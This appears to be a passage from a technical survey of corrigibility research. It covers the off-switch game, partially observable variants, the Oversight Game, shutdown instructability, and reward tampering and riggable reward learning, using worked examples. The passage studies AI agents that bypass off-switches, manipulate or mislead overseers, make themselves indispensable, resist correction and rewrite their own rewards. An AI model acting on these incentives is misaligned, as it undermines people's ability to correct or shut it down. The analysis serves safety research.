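In the market example, intervening so that no instruction is given leaves the market's chances at 50%, so the investment system would gain nothing from the arrangement and lose the 1 it paid. The second term also gives the system a reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building helpers that won't stop. But it still has no reason to keep the programmers properly informed.

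Indifference can also depend on small details of the agent's surroundings. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a simple version in which the compensation equals the utility the agent expects once it has reached a state where the button works. The agent goes to that state, and can be shut down, if avoiding it would slightly lower its expected utility, but avoids it if doing so brings a slight gain, perhaps because it can reuse the button's hardware. Designers could keep the agent exactly indifferent at all times, but then its utility function would often fail to determine what it does. If they made it defer to a human whenever there was a tie, it would defer whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, which would leave it little autonomy.

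The problem may be using one utility function for everything. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five requirements across a class of environments in which the agent can switch itself off or rewrite its own reward. It instead proposes several utilities in strict order of priority. Other researchers have proposed agents with incomplete preferences.

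### The off-switch game

Another approach gives the agent a reason to value the instruction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what that utility is. The robot can therefore treat the human's decision to switch it off as evidence that its plan was bad. The game is a simple case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a system learns what a person values by observing and interacting with them.

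The robot is considering an action and moves first. It can bypass the off-switch and carry out the action at once, switch itself off, or defer, which means telling the human what it proposes to do and waiting. If it defers, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Both receive U, the human's utility from the action, if the action happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth

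0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

Switching itself off is worth 0. If the human knows which case is true and never makes a mistake, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the off-switch working. The human's decision reveals whether U is positive and, as with value of information, the robot can't do worse on average by waiting to find out.

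In general, let q(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The robot's incentive to defer, written Δ, is how much better deferring is than its best alternative:

Δ = E[q(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

If the human is perfectly rational, Δ is the smaller of the expected gain from good actions and the expected loss from bad ones, each weighted by its probability. In the example these are 8 and 4, so Δ is 4. Neither can be negative, so a rational human never gives the robot a reason to disable the switch. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, Δ is strictly positive.

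Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e

This is less than 4 if e is above 1/3, in which case the robot acts at once instead of deferring. If the human errs half the time, her decision carries no information about U, and deferring to her is worth only 2. Waiting for lightning that had an even chance of switching the robot off would also be worth 2, for the same reason.

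The robot tolerates fewer errors as it becomes more confident. If it believes that the action is good with probability 0.95, acting at once is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so it stops deferring once the error rate passes about 9.5%. If it is certain that the action is good, it stops deferring at any error rate above zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defend this behaviour with the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows quite well what it should do, and nobody would want it to offer the toddler an off-switch.

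A constant error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² E[q′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

where q′ is the slope of q and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is uncertain and the human's decisions closely follow U. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it just as often but at random.

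In a version of the off-switch problem where the robot receives a noisy signal of what a customer wants, it produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. If designers make it more uncertain than that, it defers more and achieves less, and the loss is greater if it has more actions to choose from.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself. The robot in the game also has no way to influence the human's decision once it has deferred. If it could talk to her before she decided, the graph would contain a directed path from what it told her, through her decision, to its utility, and so would allow an instrumental control incentive on that decision. The robot might use its influence to inform her,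 but it might try to steer her instead if it thought she was likely to be wrong.

### When the robot knows things the human doesn't

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows, as well as her own preferences. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption. In this version, the human is perfectly rational and still has the same payoff as the AI assistant, but each may see something the other doesn't.

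In their example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code for the job, which is equally likely to suit only the old version or only the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
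|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the human can't tell whether it has legacy or modern code. She should then refuse on version 1.0, where running the code has an average payoff of −1, and approve on version 2.0, where the average is 2. The expected payoff is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code immediately and waits only when it has modern code, and the human keeps to the same rule, the expected payoff rises to 7/4. No other pair of policies does as well. The gain comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, where it works but the human would have refused it.

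An assistant that bypasses the off-switch may therefore still share the human's goal. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to judge an AI system by whether it defers. To accept the assistant's behaviour, the human has to trust that it shares her goals, and the off-switch was supposed to make that trust less important.

If the assistant's observations are all redundant given the human's, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant always defers. If the human's observations are redundant given the assistant's, there is an optimal pair in which it never defers. Garber and colleagues found cases where the assistant defers less when the human learns more or when the assistant learns less, the opposite of what one might expect. Letting the two communicate in a limited way can also make the assistant defer less. It never lowers their expected payoff, but it sometimes allows new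 plans in which the assistant defers only after certain observations. If either of them could report everything they had seen, the other could safely make the whole decision. In the file example, this would be worth 2 whichever of them decided.

Garber and colleagues assume that approval carries no penalty and that the game lasts a single round, so their result does not depend on impatience or human error.

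### When the robot is wrong about what the human values

A more damaging objection, from Carey's 2017 paper, is that the off-switch game requires the robot's uncertainty to be correct. If the designers have made a mistake in how the robot represents human values, the robot may be confidently wrong, and it will then learn nothing from the human's instruction that changes its plan. Yet such mistakes are one of the main reasons for having an off-switch.

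In Carey's example, the robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ represents what the human wants and is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. The robot is unsure about θ but can learn about it from the human's instructions. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which changes the robot's formula for the risky option to 2 + 52θ. A faulty robot values that option at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it chooses the risky option whatever it learns about θ. There is a 5% chance that the robot is faulty and θ is 1, in which case the human loses 50. This contributes −2.5 to her expected value. She can gain at most 2 in the other 95% of cases, so her expected value from the game is negative.

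Adding a shutdown button doesn't help by itself, because the faulty robot ignores it for the same reason it ignores everything else. If the robot is hard-coded to obey the button, the human can recommend the safe option and then order a shutdown if the robot begins the risky one. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an expected value of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the button, it takes that route and the losses return. A large reward for shutting down doesn't solve the problem either, because a working robot would also shut down to collect it, and the human would get nothing.

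Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem remains valid, because it assumes a correct model and these robots have an incorrect one. The dispute is over what a safety mechanism should assume. Carey argues that it should assume as little as possible, for example only that one small, verified module works properly even if the rest of the system doesn't. *AGI Safety Literature Review* describes the wider debate as one over whether a CIRL agent's readiness to override instructions is a feature, as Milli and colleagues suggested in 2017, or a bug, as Carey thinks. It is a feature if the robot's model of human values is better than the human's instructions, but the robot can't be trusted to judge this, because it would use the same model to decide.

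### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the single decision to a repeated interaction. It adds a simple control layer to an already trained AI system without altering the system itself. At each step, the AI chooses whether to "play" (act on its own) or "ask", and at the same time the human chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee" it. The human can correct the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and she oversees, so safety depends on the AI choosing to ask.

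The main theorem applies to Markov potential games. In these games, if either player changes policy, that player's expected reward changes by exactly as much as a single shared function, called the potential. Overman and Bayati also assume that the part of the human's reward outside the potential doesn't fall when the AI switches from asking to playing. Under these conditions, if the AI gains by playing instead of asking in some state, the switch can't make the human worse off. The AI's gain equals the rise in the potential, and the human's reward includes that same rise.

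The easiest way to satisfy these assumptions is to give both players the same reward, but the theorem then becomes trivial because anything that helps one helps the other. Overman and Bayati use a shared reward that penalises unsafe actions, asking and overseeing. They show that if any safe pair of policies exists, one such pair uses the least oversight possible, and neither player can reduce the penalty further without giving up safety. The designers have to define which actions are unsafe, so Carey's objection applies too. If they classify a harmful action as safe, the reward gives the AI no reason to ask about it and the human no reason to check.

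Overman and Bayati tested the game in two settings. In a small grid world, they trained an agent to reach a goal and then placed lava on its usual route. The simulated human could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, so her corrections were random safe moves. Both players intervened about half the time at first and about 28% of the time after training. The trained agent reached the goal without entering the lava.

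The other test used 144 decision problems based on ToolEmu, a benchmark in which AI assistants use simulated tools such as email and payment services. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned separately, played the AI and the human. The AI learned to ask at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the simulated human learned to oversee at similar rates. These results show that two learners can coordinate when their shared reward favours it, but not how a real person would behave or whether an AI would still ask if its reward favoured acting alone.

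### Shutdown games

The proposals so far use different models and make different assumptions about the human, which makes them hard to compare. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, which is also chapter 4 of Carey's thesis, put several of them into one kind of causal influence diagram, the shutdown game. It contains at least this path:

first decision → human's instruction → second decision → shutdown → human's utility

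The agent makes both decisions. The first may influence the human's instruction, and the second is the agent's response to it. Shutdown is a separate variable because an agent may try to stop and fail, for example if it has already built helpers that continue its work. The human can follow any rule for giving instructions, rational or not. A policy is "beneficial" if the human's expected utility is at least 0, which represents a neutral outcome.

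Carey and Everitt's running example is a chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping people talking. The user is equally likely to value the conversation at 1 or −1, and gets 0 if the chatbot shuts down. Without manipulation, she asks it to stop only if she dislikes the conversation. A chatbot that obeys her request without manipulating her gives her an expected utility of 1/2, but so does one that manipulates her into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite. An adequate definition of control has to distinguish these two chatbots.

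Carey and Everitt call a policy "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience.** If the human gives the instruction, the agent shuts down: P(shutdown | do(instruction)) = 1.
- **Vigilance.** The human gives the instruction whenever, given what she can observe, she would expect shutdown to be better for her than letting the agent continue. The agent has to ensure that this happens.
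- **Caution.** The human's expected utility would be at least 0 if the agent shut down: E[U(shutdown)] ≥ 0.

The intervention in the definition of obedience matters because an agent could avoid ever disobeying in practice by making sure the instruction never came. Such an agent might still fail to shut down if somebody imposed the instruction from outside. Carey and Everitt call a policy "weakly" shutdown instructable if it is cautious, ensures vigilance, and obeys all the instructions that actually occur.

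Together, the three conditions guarantee that the policy is beneficial. The human's possible observations fall into two groups. In the first, shutdown is better for her than letting the agent continue. A vigilant human then tells the agent to shut down and an obedient agent complies, so she receives the utility of shutdown. In the second, the agent's policy is at least as good for her as shutdown. Her overall expected utility is therefore at least E[U(shutdown)], which caution ensures is at least 0.

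If any one of the conditions is missing, the proof fails. Suppose an agent's work is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20 to the human, shutdown is worth 0, and she can normally see which kind of work it is doing. If all three conditions hold, she stops the bad work and her expected utility is 5. There are three ways for this to go wrong:

- A disobedient agent ignores her instruction and continues in both cases, so her expected utility is −5.
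- An agent that hides the evidence of bad work leaves her without a reason to stop it. Its average value to her is now −5, so a vigilant human would always shut it down, but if the agent also convinces her that all is well, she lets it continue and gets −5.
- An agent without caution makes itself indispensable, for instance by taking over a power supply so that shutting it down would cost her 30. Even when its work is worth −20, she is better off letting it continue. She is vigilant and the agent would obey her, but her expected utility is still −5.

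These conditions cover most of what Soares and colleagues meant by corrigibility, including the shutdown of any helpers, but not all of their ban on manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human would not stop it if the overall result was good enough. Soares and colleagues' ban also covers attempts to manipulate, but this definition concerns only the agent's behavior and its consequences, so people can test it without knowing what the agent intends.

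### Control or good judgement

Vigilance requires constant supervision, which may be impractical. The alternative is an agent that judges for itself when to shut down. Carey and Everitt call a policy "shutdown aligned" if the agent shuts down whenever the human's observations imply that shutdown would be better for her, whether or not she gives the instruction. If the agent is also cautious, almost the same proof shows that the policy is beneficial. The chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she asks is shutdown aligned, because it stops exactly when she dislikes the conversation.

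The difference between the two chatbots appears if the user's values change. If she comes to care only about having her instructions obeyed, the manipulative chatbot still disobeys her, and her expected utility is −1, compared with 0 if it had shut down. Turner suggested in 2020 that the underlying reason to want corrigible systems is that they would not obstruct people who changed their minds. A policy is "non-obstructive" if the human does at least as well as she would under shutdown, even after such a change. Carey proves that a policy has this property for every change that leaves the human vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. This is a strong argument for obedience over good judgement, but it applies only to people who stay vigilant. It also leaves out caution, so an agent that has made itself indispensable can still be non-obstructive.

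### Which algorithms meet the conditions

| Algorithm | Obedience | Vigilance and caution |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Only for instructions that actually occur, and only if the agent's first decision can't prevent it from obeying later | Assumed |
| Causal indifference | Yes, if an obedient policy exists | Assumed |
| CIRL | Only if obeying is best according to the agent's model | Not guaranteed |
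| Constrained optimisation | Imposed as a constraint | Imposed as constraints |

The proofs for both indifference methods make the large assumption that an agent with no interest in influencing the instruction will leave the human overseer vigilant. An agent can leave its overseer uninformed without trying to deceive her, because informing her takes effort and gains the agent nothing. Removing the instrumental control incentive on the instruction prevents deliberate interference, but it also removes a reason to help the overseer give the right instruction.

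CIRL gives the agent a reason to care about the human's welfare, and under strict conditions it produces a shutdown-aligned policy. The agent must know the human's values and everything she observes, in which case it would hardly need her instructions. Its decision must also determine whether it shuts down, and she must never request a shutdown that would leave her worse off.

Carey and Everitt's own algorithm, constrained optimisation, maximises any chosen utility function subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. It works by definition, provided some policy meets all three constraints. But vigilance and caution both depend on the human's true utility function, so if the designers get that function wrong, those constraints will be wrong too. If they could specify it correctly, they could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less use for an off-switch.

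Carey suggests approximations that don't require full knowledge of human values. To keep the overseer vigilant, designers could have AI advisers debate the merits of a plan, or detect lies with interpretability tools, which examine a system's internal workings. To encourage caution, they could penalise effects that are large or hard to reverse. However, the theorem on obstruction requires vigilance with probability 1, and nobody has shown that these methods come close enough to that.

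Obedience requires a definition of shutdown, though it doesn't depend on human values. A simple machine can just be unplugged. But a system that runs an electricity network can't safely stop all at once, and one that has handed its work to other agents may have little left to switch off. In Carey's ideal shutdown, the system stops influencing the world and responsibly returns control to its user. Soares and colleagues warned in 2015 that safe shutdown was hard to define, and the question had still received little attention by 2024.

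## Corruption of the reward or utility function

An operator who finds that an agent has the wrong goal may prefer to change its utility or reward function while it is running instead of shutting it down. But if the operator can change these functions, a hacker, a software bug or the agent itself may be able to change them too. Incentive analysis can help show when an agent would gain by rewriting its own goal or by protecting it from change.

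### Three ways to judge a change of goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues showed in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that Omohundro's claim that agents protect their goals holds only for agents that evaluate their plans in a certain way. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the utility function that the agent will use at the next step. The agent can select any utility function. Real systems have less control over themselves, but if an agent with unlimited control has no reason to misuse it, the same should be true of an agent with less.

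They compared three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts its own actions as if its policy could never change.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts that a new goal would make it act differently.

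Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that the agent currently wins 60% of its games, and that it would win only 10% if it had no reason to play well. If a win is worth 1, the three agents value their options per game as follows:

| Agent | Leave the goal alone | Replace the goal |
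|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Everitt and colleagues proved that replacing its goal is optimal for any hedonistic agent that has the option. Afterwards the agent might care only about surviving to keep receiving its perfect score, which would make it hard to stop, or it might not care whether anyone shut it down. The ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself, so it may damage itself by accident, while the realistic agent leaves its goal alone.

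According to the theorem about realistic agents, if such an agent's initial policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts also chooses actions that are optimal by the original utility function. The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would do worse after some observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so the new policy has a lower expected utility than the old one, and an optimal agent rejects it.

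Hibbard had reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but he assumed that an agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. His result shows that at least one optimal policy leaves the goal unchanged. The 2016 theorem covers all optimal policies, however the agent breaks ties. It also doesn't require a utility function that penalises self-modification, so the agent can still make harmless changes such as speeding up its own code.

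However, the theorem does require an agent that always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, considered agents whose choices may fall short of the best by up to ε. Let γ be the discount factor, so that a unit of utility one step from now is worth γ today, and let the agent earn between 0 and 1 at each step. After t steps in which the agent could modify itself, the value it has lost can be as high as

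min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ))

The second term is the most that any agent could earn from that point on. The loss can grow exponentially because discounting makes distant damage look small. A modification that will destroy ε / γ^(t−1) units of value t − 1 steps from now reduces the present discounted value by only ε, so an agent that tolerates errors of size ε may accept it. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the possible loss starts at 0.01, passes 0.1 after 22 steps and reaches the maximum of 10 after 66 steps.

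Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous in this model. A perfect optimiser whose utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 can lose at most about 0.2 with the same discount factor, no matter how long it runs. All these figures are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues did not model a human who might correct the agent. The results show that being nearly rational does not guarantee that an agent keeps its goal, though real agents may not deteriorate this quickly.

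### The reward function as a variable

The chess agent's command changes its goal directly. In many systems, the reward function is instead a separate program, which the users may update as they learn what they want. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) represent this in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* with an influence diagram in which the reward function has its own node at every time step.

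Let S_t be the state of the world at time t, Θ_t the reward function implemented at that time, and Θ* the intended reward function. The agent receives the reward R(S_t; Θ_t), while the designers want it to earn R(S_t; Θ*). The next implemented function, Θ_{t+1}, can depend on Θ_t, Θ*, S_t and the agent's action. Users can therefore change it by correcting it, and the agent can change it by interfering.

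The designers hope that the implemented reward function will eventually match the intended one if certain conditions hold. For example, the agent must not edit the program or falsify the feedback that trains it. Everitt and colleagues define reward function tampering as influencing the implemented function by breaking one of these conditions, so dodging a correction can count as tampering even if the agent never touches the program. To identify tampering, an analyst has to specify which part of the world is the reward function and what the designers assumed about it.

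The agent's first action, A₁, can affect the next reward, R₂, in two ways:

A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

The designers want the agent to earn its reward through the state. Because the agent can also influence its reward through Θ₂, it may have an instrumental control incentive on its future reward function. But if the implemented function already gives the maximum reward in every state, the agent gains nothing by changing it.

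To compare designs, Everitt and colleagues use a small gridworld in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step its reward is

Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The intended task is to collect diamonds and not rocks, so Θ_diamond should be +1 and Θ_rock should be −1. By mistake, the two values start reversed. If the agent passes over the tile where a user stands, the user corrects both values. Two other tiles represent the values, and the agent can switch either value between −1 and +1 by stepping on its tile. The designers assume that the agent will neither walk around the user nor visit these two tiles.

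An optimal standard agent, which maximises the reward it receives, sets both values to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, it receives 2 per step, while the intended function would give it 0.

An agent may be able to corrupt its reward even if its designers gave it no way to do so. Some versions of Super Mario, for example, contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves, and a capable agent could in principle use it to set its own score. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* considers an agent with an action called REWIRE, which fixes all its future rewards at a value higher than any it could earn legitimately. The paper proves that such an agent should choose REWIRE whenever it can, whatever else it believes about the world.

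An agent that has raised its own reward also has a reason to stop people from lowering it again. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that such an agent would hide its intentions until it could resist being shut down, and that even the prospect of tampering could give it reasons to deceive people and preserve itself. Besides the path in the diagram, this argument requires that the agent foresee the opportunity to tamper, care about rewards far in the future and be able to carry out a long plan.

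Adding a penalty for tampering to the reward function doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that replaces its reward function also removes the penalty (Everitt and Hutter, 2018).

### Judging the future by the present reward function

A better remedy is to have the agent evaluate its plans with the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. They suggest that Schmidhuber may have been the first to propose it, in his design for a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. At time k, a standard agent maximises the expected value of

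R(S_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_{k+2}) + …

The modified agent instead maximises the expected value of

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_k) + …

Future reward functions no longer appear in the sum, so the agent can't raise its score by inflating them. It can't influence Θ_k either, because Θ_k was set before it acted.

This method requires an agent to predict future states separately from future rewards. Many learning systems only estimate how much reward each action will bring, and in 2018 Everitt and Hutter did not know how to adapt the method to these systems. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) adapts the idea for practical off-policy learning, in which a system estimates the value of actions from experience that a different policy may have produced.

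An agent of this kind can still undo its own work, pushing rocks into the goal area for several steps and then, after a correction, pushing them out again to make room for diamonds. How it responds to this possibility depends on whether it accounts for future goal changes when planning.

Suppose that it does. Its next action, A₂, will serve whatever reward function is then in place, so the diagram contains the path

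A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R(S₃; Θ₁)

The agent can control what it does next by controlling Θ₂. Under assumptions discussed below, its only reason to influence Θ₂ is to preserve its present goal. This agent is the realistic agent from the 2016 paper. In the gridworld, it stays away from the two value tiles but also avoids the user, so it keeps its faulty reward function and gathers rocks. By the 2021 definition, it has tampered with its reward function, because the designers assumed that it would not walk around the user.

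If the agent ignores future changes to its reward function, it plans as if it would choose every later action with its present one. No path then leads from its action through Θ₂ to its score, so it has no reason to change or protect the function. In the gridworld, it neither avoids the user nor visits the value tiles. The user, who is on its route, corrects its reward function, and it gathers diamonds as intended. But the agent does not seek this correction, and it would have no reason to go to the user if the user stood off its route.

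The agent that ignores changes closely resembles the ignorant agent, which was treated as a failure in the 2016 paper. The verdicts differ because the assumptions about the initial goal differ. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues measured performance by the original utility function and assumed it was right, so indifference to changes could only do harm. In the gridworld, the original reward function is wrong and a user is ready to correct it.

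The learning algorithm may determine whether an agent ignores changes or plans for them. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore changes, because it estimates the value of an action as if the agent will take the best action next. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes, may naturally plan for changes.

### What the proofs assume

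The result for the agent that plans for changes depends on three assumptions about the reward function, while the result for the agent that ignores changes depends on only two.

Both agents need a private reward function, meaning one that affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If people or other programs can inspect the function and react to it, the agent may gain by changing it, for example by adopting a more cooperative goal to persuade others to work with it. Omohundro's example of an agent that visibly acquires a taste for revenge also violates this assumption.

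The reward function must also be state-based for both agents, meaning that the reward at any time depends on the state and not on which reward function is in place at that time. If the present function gave a bonus for every step at which Θ_rock was +1, either agent would have a reason to keep that value at +1, even if it never moved another rock. If designers instead tried to prevent tampering by including a penalty for any change to the function, an agent that would otherwise have ignored changes would have a reason to avoid the user and could therefore resist correction.

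Only the agent that plans for changes to its reward function needs the assumption that the reward function is uninformative, meaning that it provides no information about how the world will develop beyond what the state and action already provide. Otherwise, this agent might change its reward function because it could learn something useful from the user's reaction. The agent that ignores changes has no reason to do this, because it plans as if it will never see its future reward functions.

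Everitt and colleagues accept that these assumptions will often not fully hold. None of them appears in the informal argument that an agent should judge the future by its present goal. The analysis is useful partly because it makes them explicit as missing arrows in a diagram.

### Learning a reward function without steering it

The agent that ignores changes to its goal cannot prepare for a correction. It keeps pushing rocks even if the user is obviously about to ask for diamonds. An agent could plan ahead if it treated the user's corrections as evidence about what it should be doing. But an agent that learns its goal while pursuing it may steer its learning towards a goal that is easier to achieve.

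Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer. The child can get a reward of 10 as a banker if that is the right career, or 1 as a doctor if that is. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable because the agent's policy affects which reward function it should expect to learn. If asking the mother carried a penalty of 1, the child would still ask her and get 9, although asking her would be the worse choice by the standards of either career.

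An agent can still benefit from manipulating an unriggable process, which is one where the expected reward function is the same whatever the agent does. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can change the rule so that it earns 1 if the other side wins. Either way, there is a 50% chance that its reward will favour white, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains by making the change, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

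An uninfluenceable process prevents this kind of manipulation too. The right reward function is then a fact about the environment, and the agent's observations only provide evidence about it. Formally, let h be a complete history of actions and observations, let μ be a possible environment, and let η be a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment. A process is uninfluenceable if some η satisfies

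P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h)

for every reward function R and history h. If the parents always agree, for example, asking either of them simply reveals which career is right. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the parental example by training Q-learning agents in a 4 × 3 gridworld. The agent could take money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and it lost 0.1 for each step. The standard agent gave each career equal weight until it first reached either parent, then updated its goal. The other agent used a counterfactual rule, under which the right career was the one the mother would name if the agent went straight to her.

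| What the parents would say | Standard agent's behaviour | Standard agent's reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids both parents and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the standard agent knows what the mother will say, but her answer doesn't count until the agent hears it. In the second, it knows that either parent would tell it to become a doctor, so it asks neither. It expects a reward of 4.9 by its own measure. The rewards in the table are measured by the mother's answer, which favors the counterfactual agent by design. But the standard agent's refusal to ask is a fault whichever parent's answer is used, because both would have given the same one.

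### Two kinds of uninfluenceable agent

Direct learning is one of two ways Everitt and colleagues describe to build an agent with an uninfluenceable learning process. The agent tries to maximise the intended reward and uses whatever the user provides as evidence about it. CIRL, the approach behind the off-switch game, works this way. The agent can't tamper with Θ* because it can't influence it. Under versions of the three assumptions adapted to the user's data, the only reason the agent could have to influence the data is to learn more from them. In the gridworld, if the agent knows that the user is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as it can and then gathers diamonds. It would not learn from a source that it knew to be unreliable.

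Direct learning requires a rule that specifies how likely the user is to provide particular data if a particular reward function is the intended one. The designers have to supply this rule, because the agent never observes the intended rewards and so can't learn the rule by comparing them with the data. The designers might assume that the user acts roughly rationally towards the goal, but data that the agent has corrupted may not fit this assumption. Everitt and Hutter imagine an AI system that runs a city and learns what its residents want from an online form, until it discovers that it can fill in the form itself. If the designers' rule treated every form as a resident's opinion, the system could learn preferences that no resident held.

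Richer feedback would make corrupt rewards easier to detect. If users only rate the current situation with a number, a high rating could mean that the situation is good or that something has corrupted the rating. Everitt and Hutter recommend "decoupled" feedback, which also covers past, future or imaginary situations, so that the system can check pieces of evidence against each other. With enough decoupled feedback, a system can infer the right goal even if some of the data are corrupt.

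The other approach is to have the agent maximise a counterfactual reward function, the one the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with a reward function written in an envelope. If the agent must maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own message. It gains nothing by doing so if it must maximise what the envelope would have contained had nobody turned the agent on. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, suppose the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. Once the agent has learned how the user makes corrections, it can work out that the user would have chosen diamonds, so it gathers them.

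A counterfactual agent doesn't need the designers' rule for interpreting feedback, but it must predict what would have happened if it had followed a safe policy. It may also ignore a correction that the user would not have made under that policy. Suppose the agent pushes diamonds against a door, and the user changes the reward function to keep the door clear. Under the safe policy, the diamonds would not have moved and the user would not have made the change, so the agent has no reason to follow the new reward function.

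Neither approach guarantees that the agent will learn by acceptable means. Under both, the agent may have an incentive to seek more information, and it might interrogate the user by force to get it. Both also assume that the user has a fixed intention for the agent to discover. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) drops this assumption and models people whose values change, partly because of what the AI system does. An event can then be good by a person's earlier values and bad by their later ones. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment and finds that each may fail to prevent undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical.

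### Protecting a goal and correcting it

A hacker and an authorised user may change a reward function in exactly the same way. In the 2021 diagram, both changes act on the same variable, Θ₂. The designs differ in how they treat the two:

| Design | The user's correction | A hacker's change |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | Resists it if it would lower the reward received | Resists it if it would lower the reward received |
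| Present function, planning for changes | Resists it | Resists it |
| Present function, ignoring changes | Does not resist | Does not resist |
| Direct learning | Learns from it if the agent's model treats it as informative | Learns from it if the agent's model treats it as informative |
| Counterfactual function | Follows it if it would also have happened under the safe policy | Follows it if it would also have happened under the safe policy |

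A realistic agent, which plans for changes to its goal, judges every new goal by its present one. By that standard, a correction is as harmful as an attack if both would change what the agent does. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that the argument for the safety of a realistic agent with the right goal also implies that the agent will resist correction if its goal is wrong. They added that if a realistic agent learns its values through changes to its utility function, it will have a reason to modify itself so that it stops learning. It may also stop exploring its surroundings, because exploration usually lowers the utility it expects.

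The 2021 paper shows that an agent that ignores changes to its reward function has no incentive to influence that function if it is private and state-based. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding from the 2016 and 2021 papers that an agent has a "formally derived" incentive to modify human enforcement that keeps it from its goal. An agent that plans for changes to its reward function can have such an incentive.

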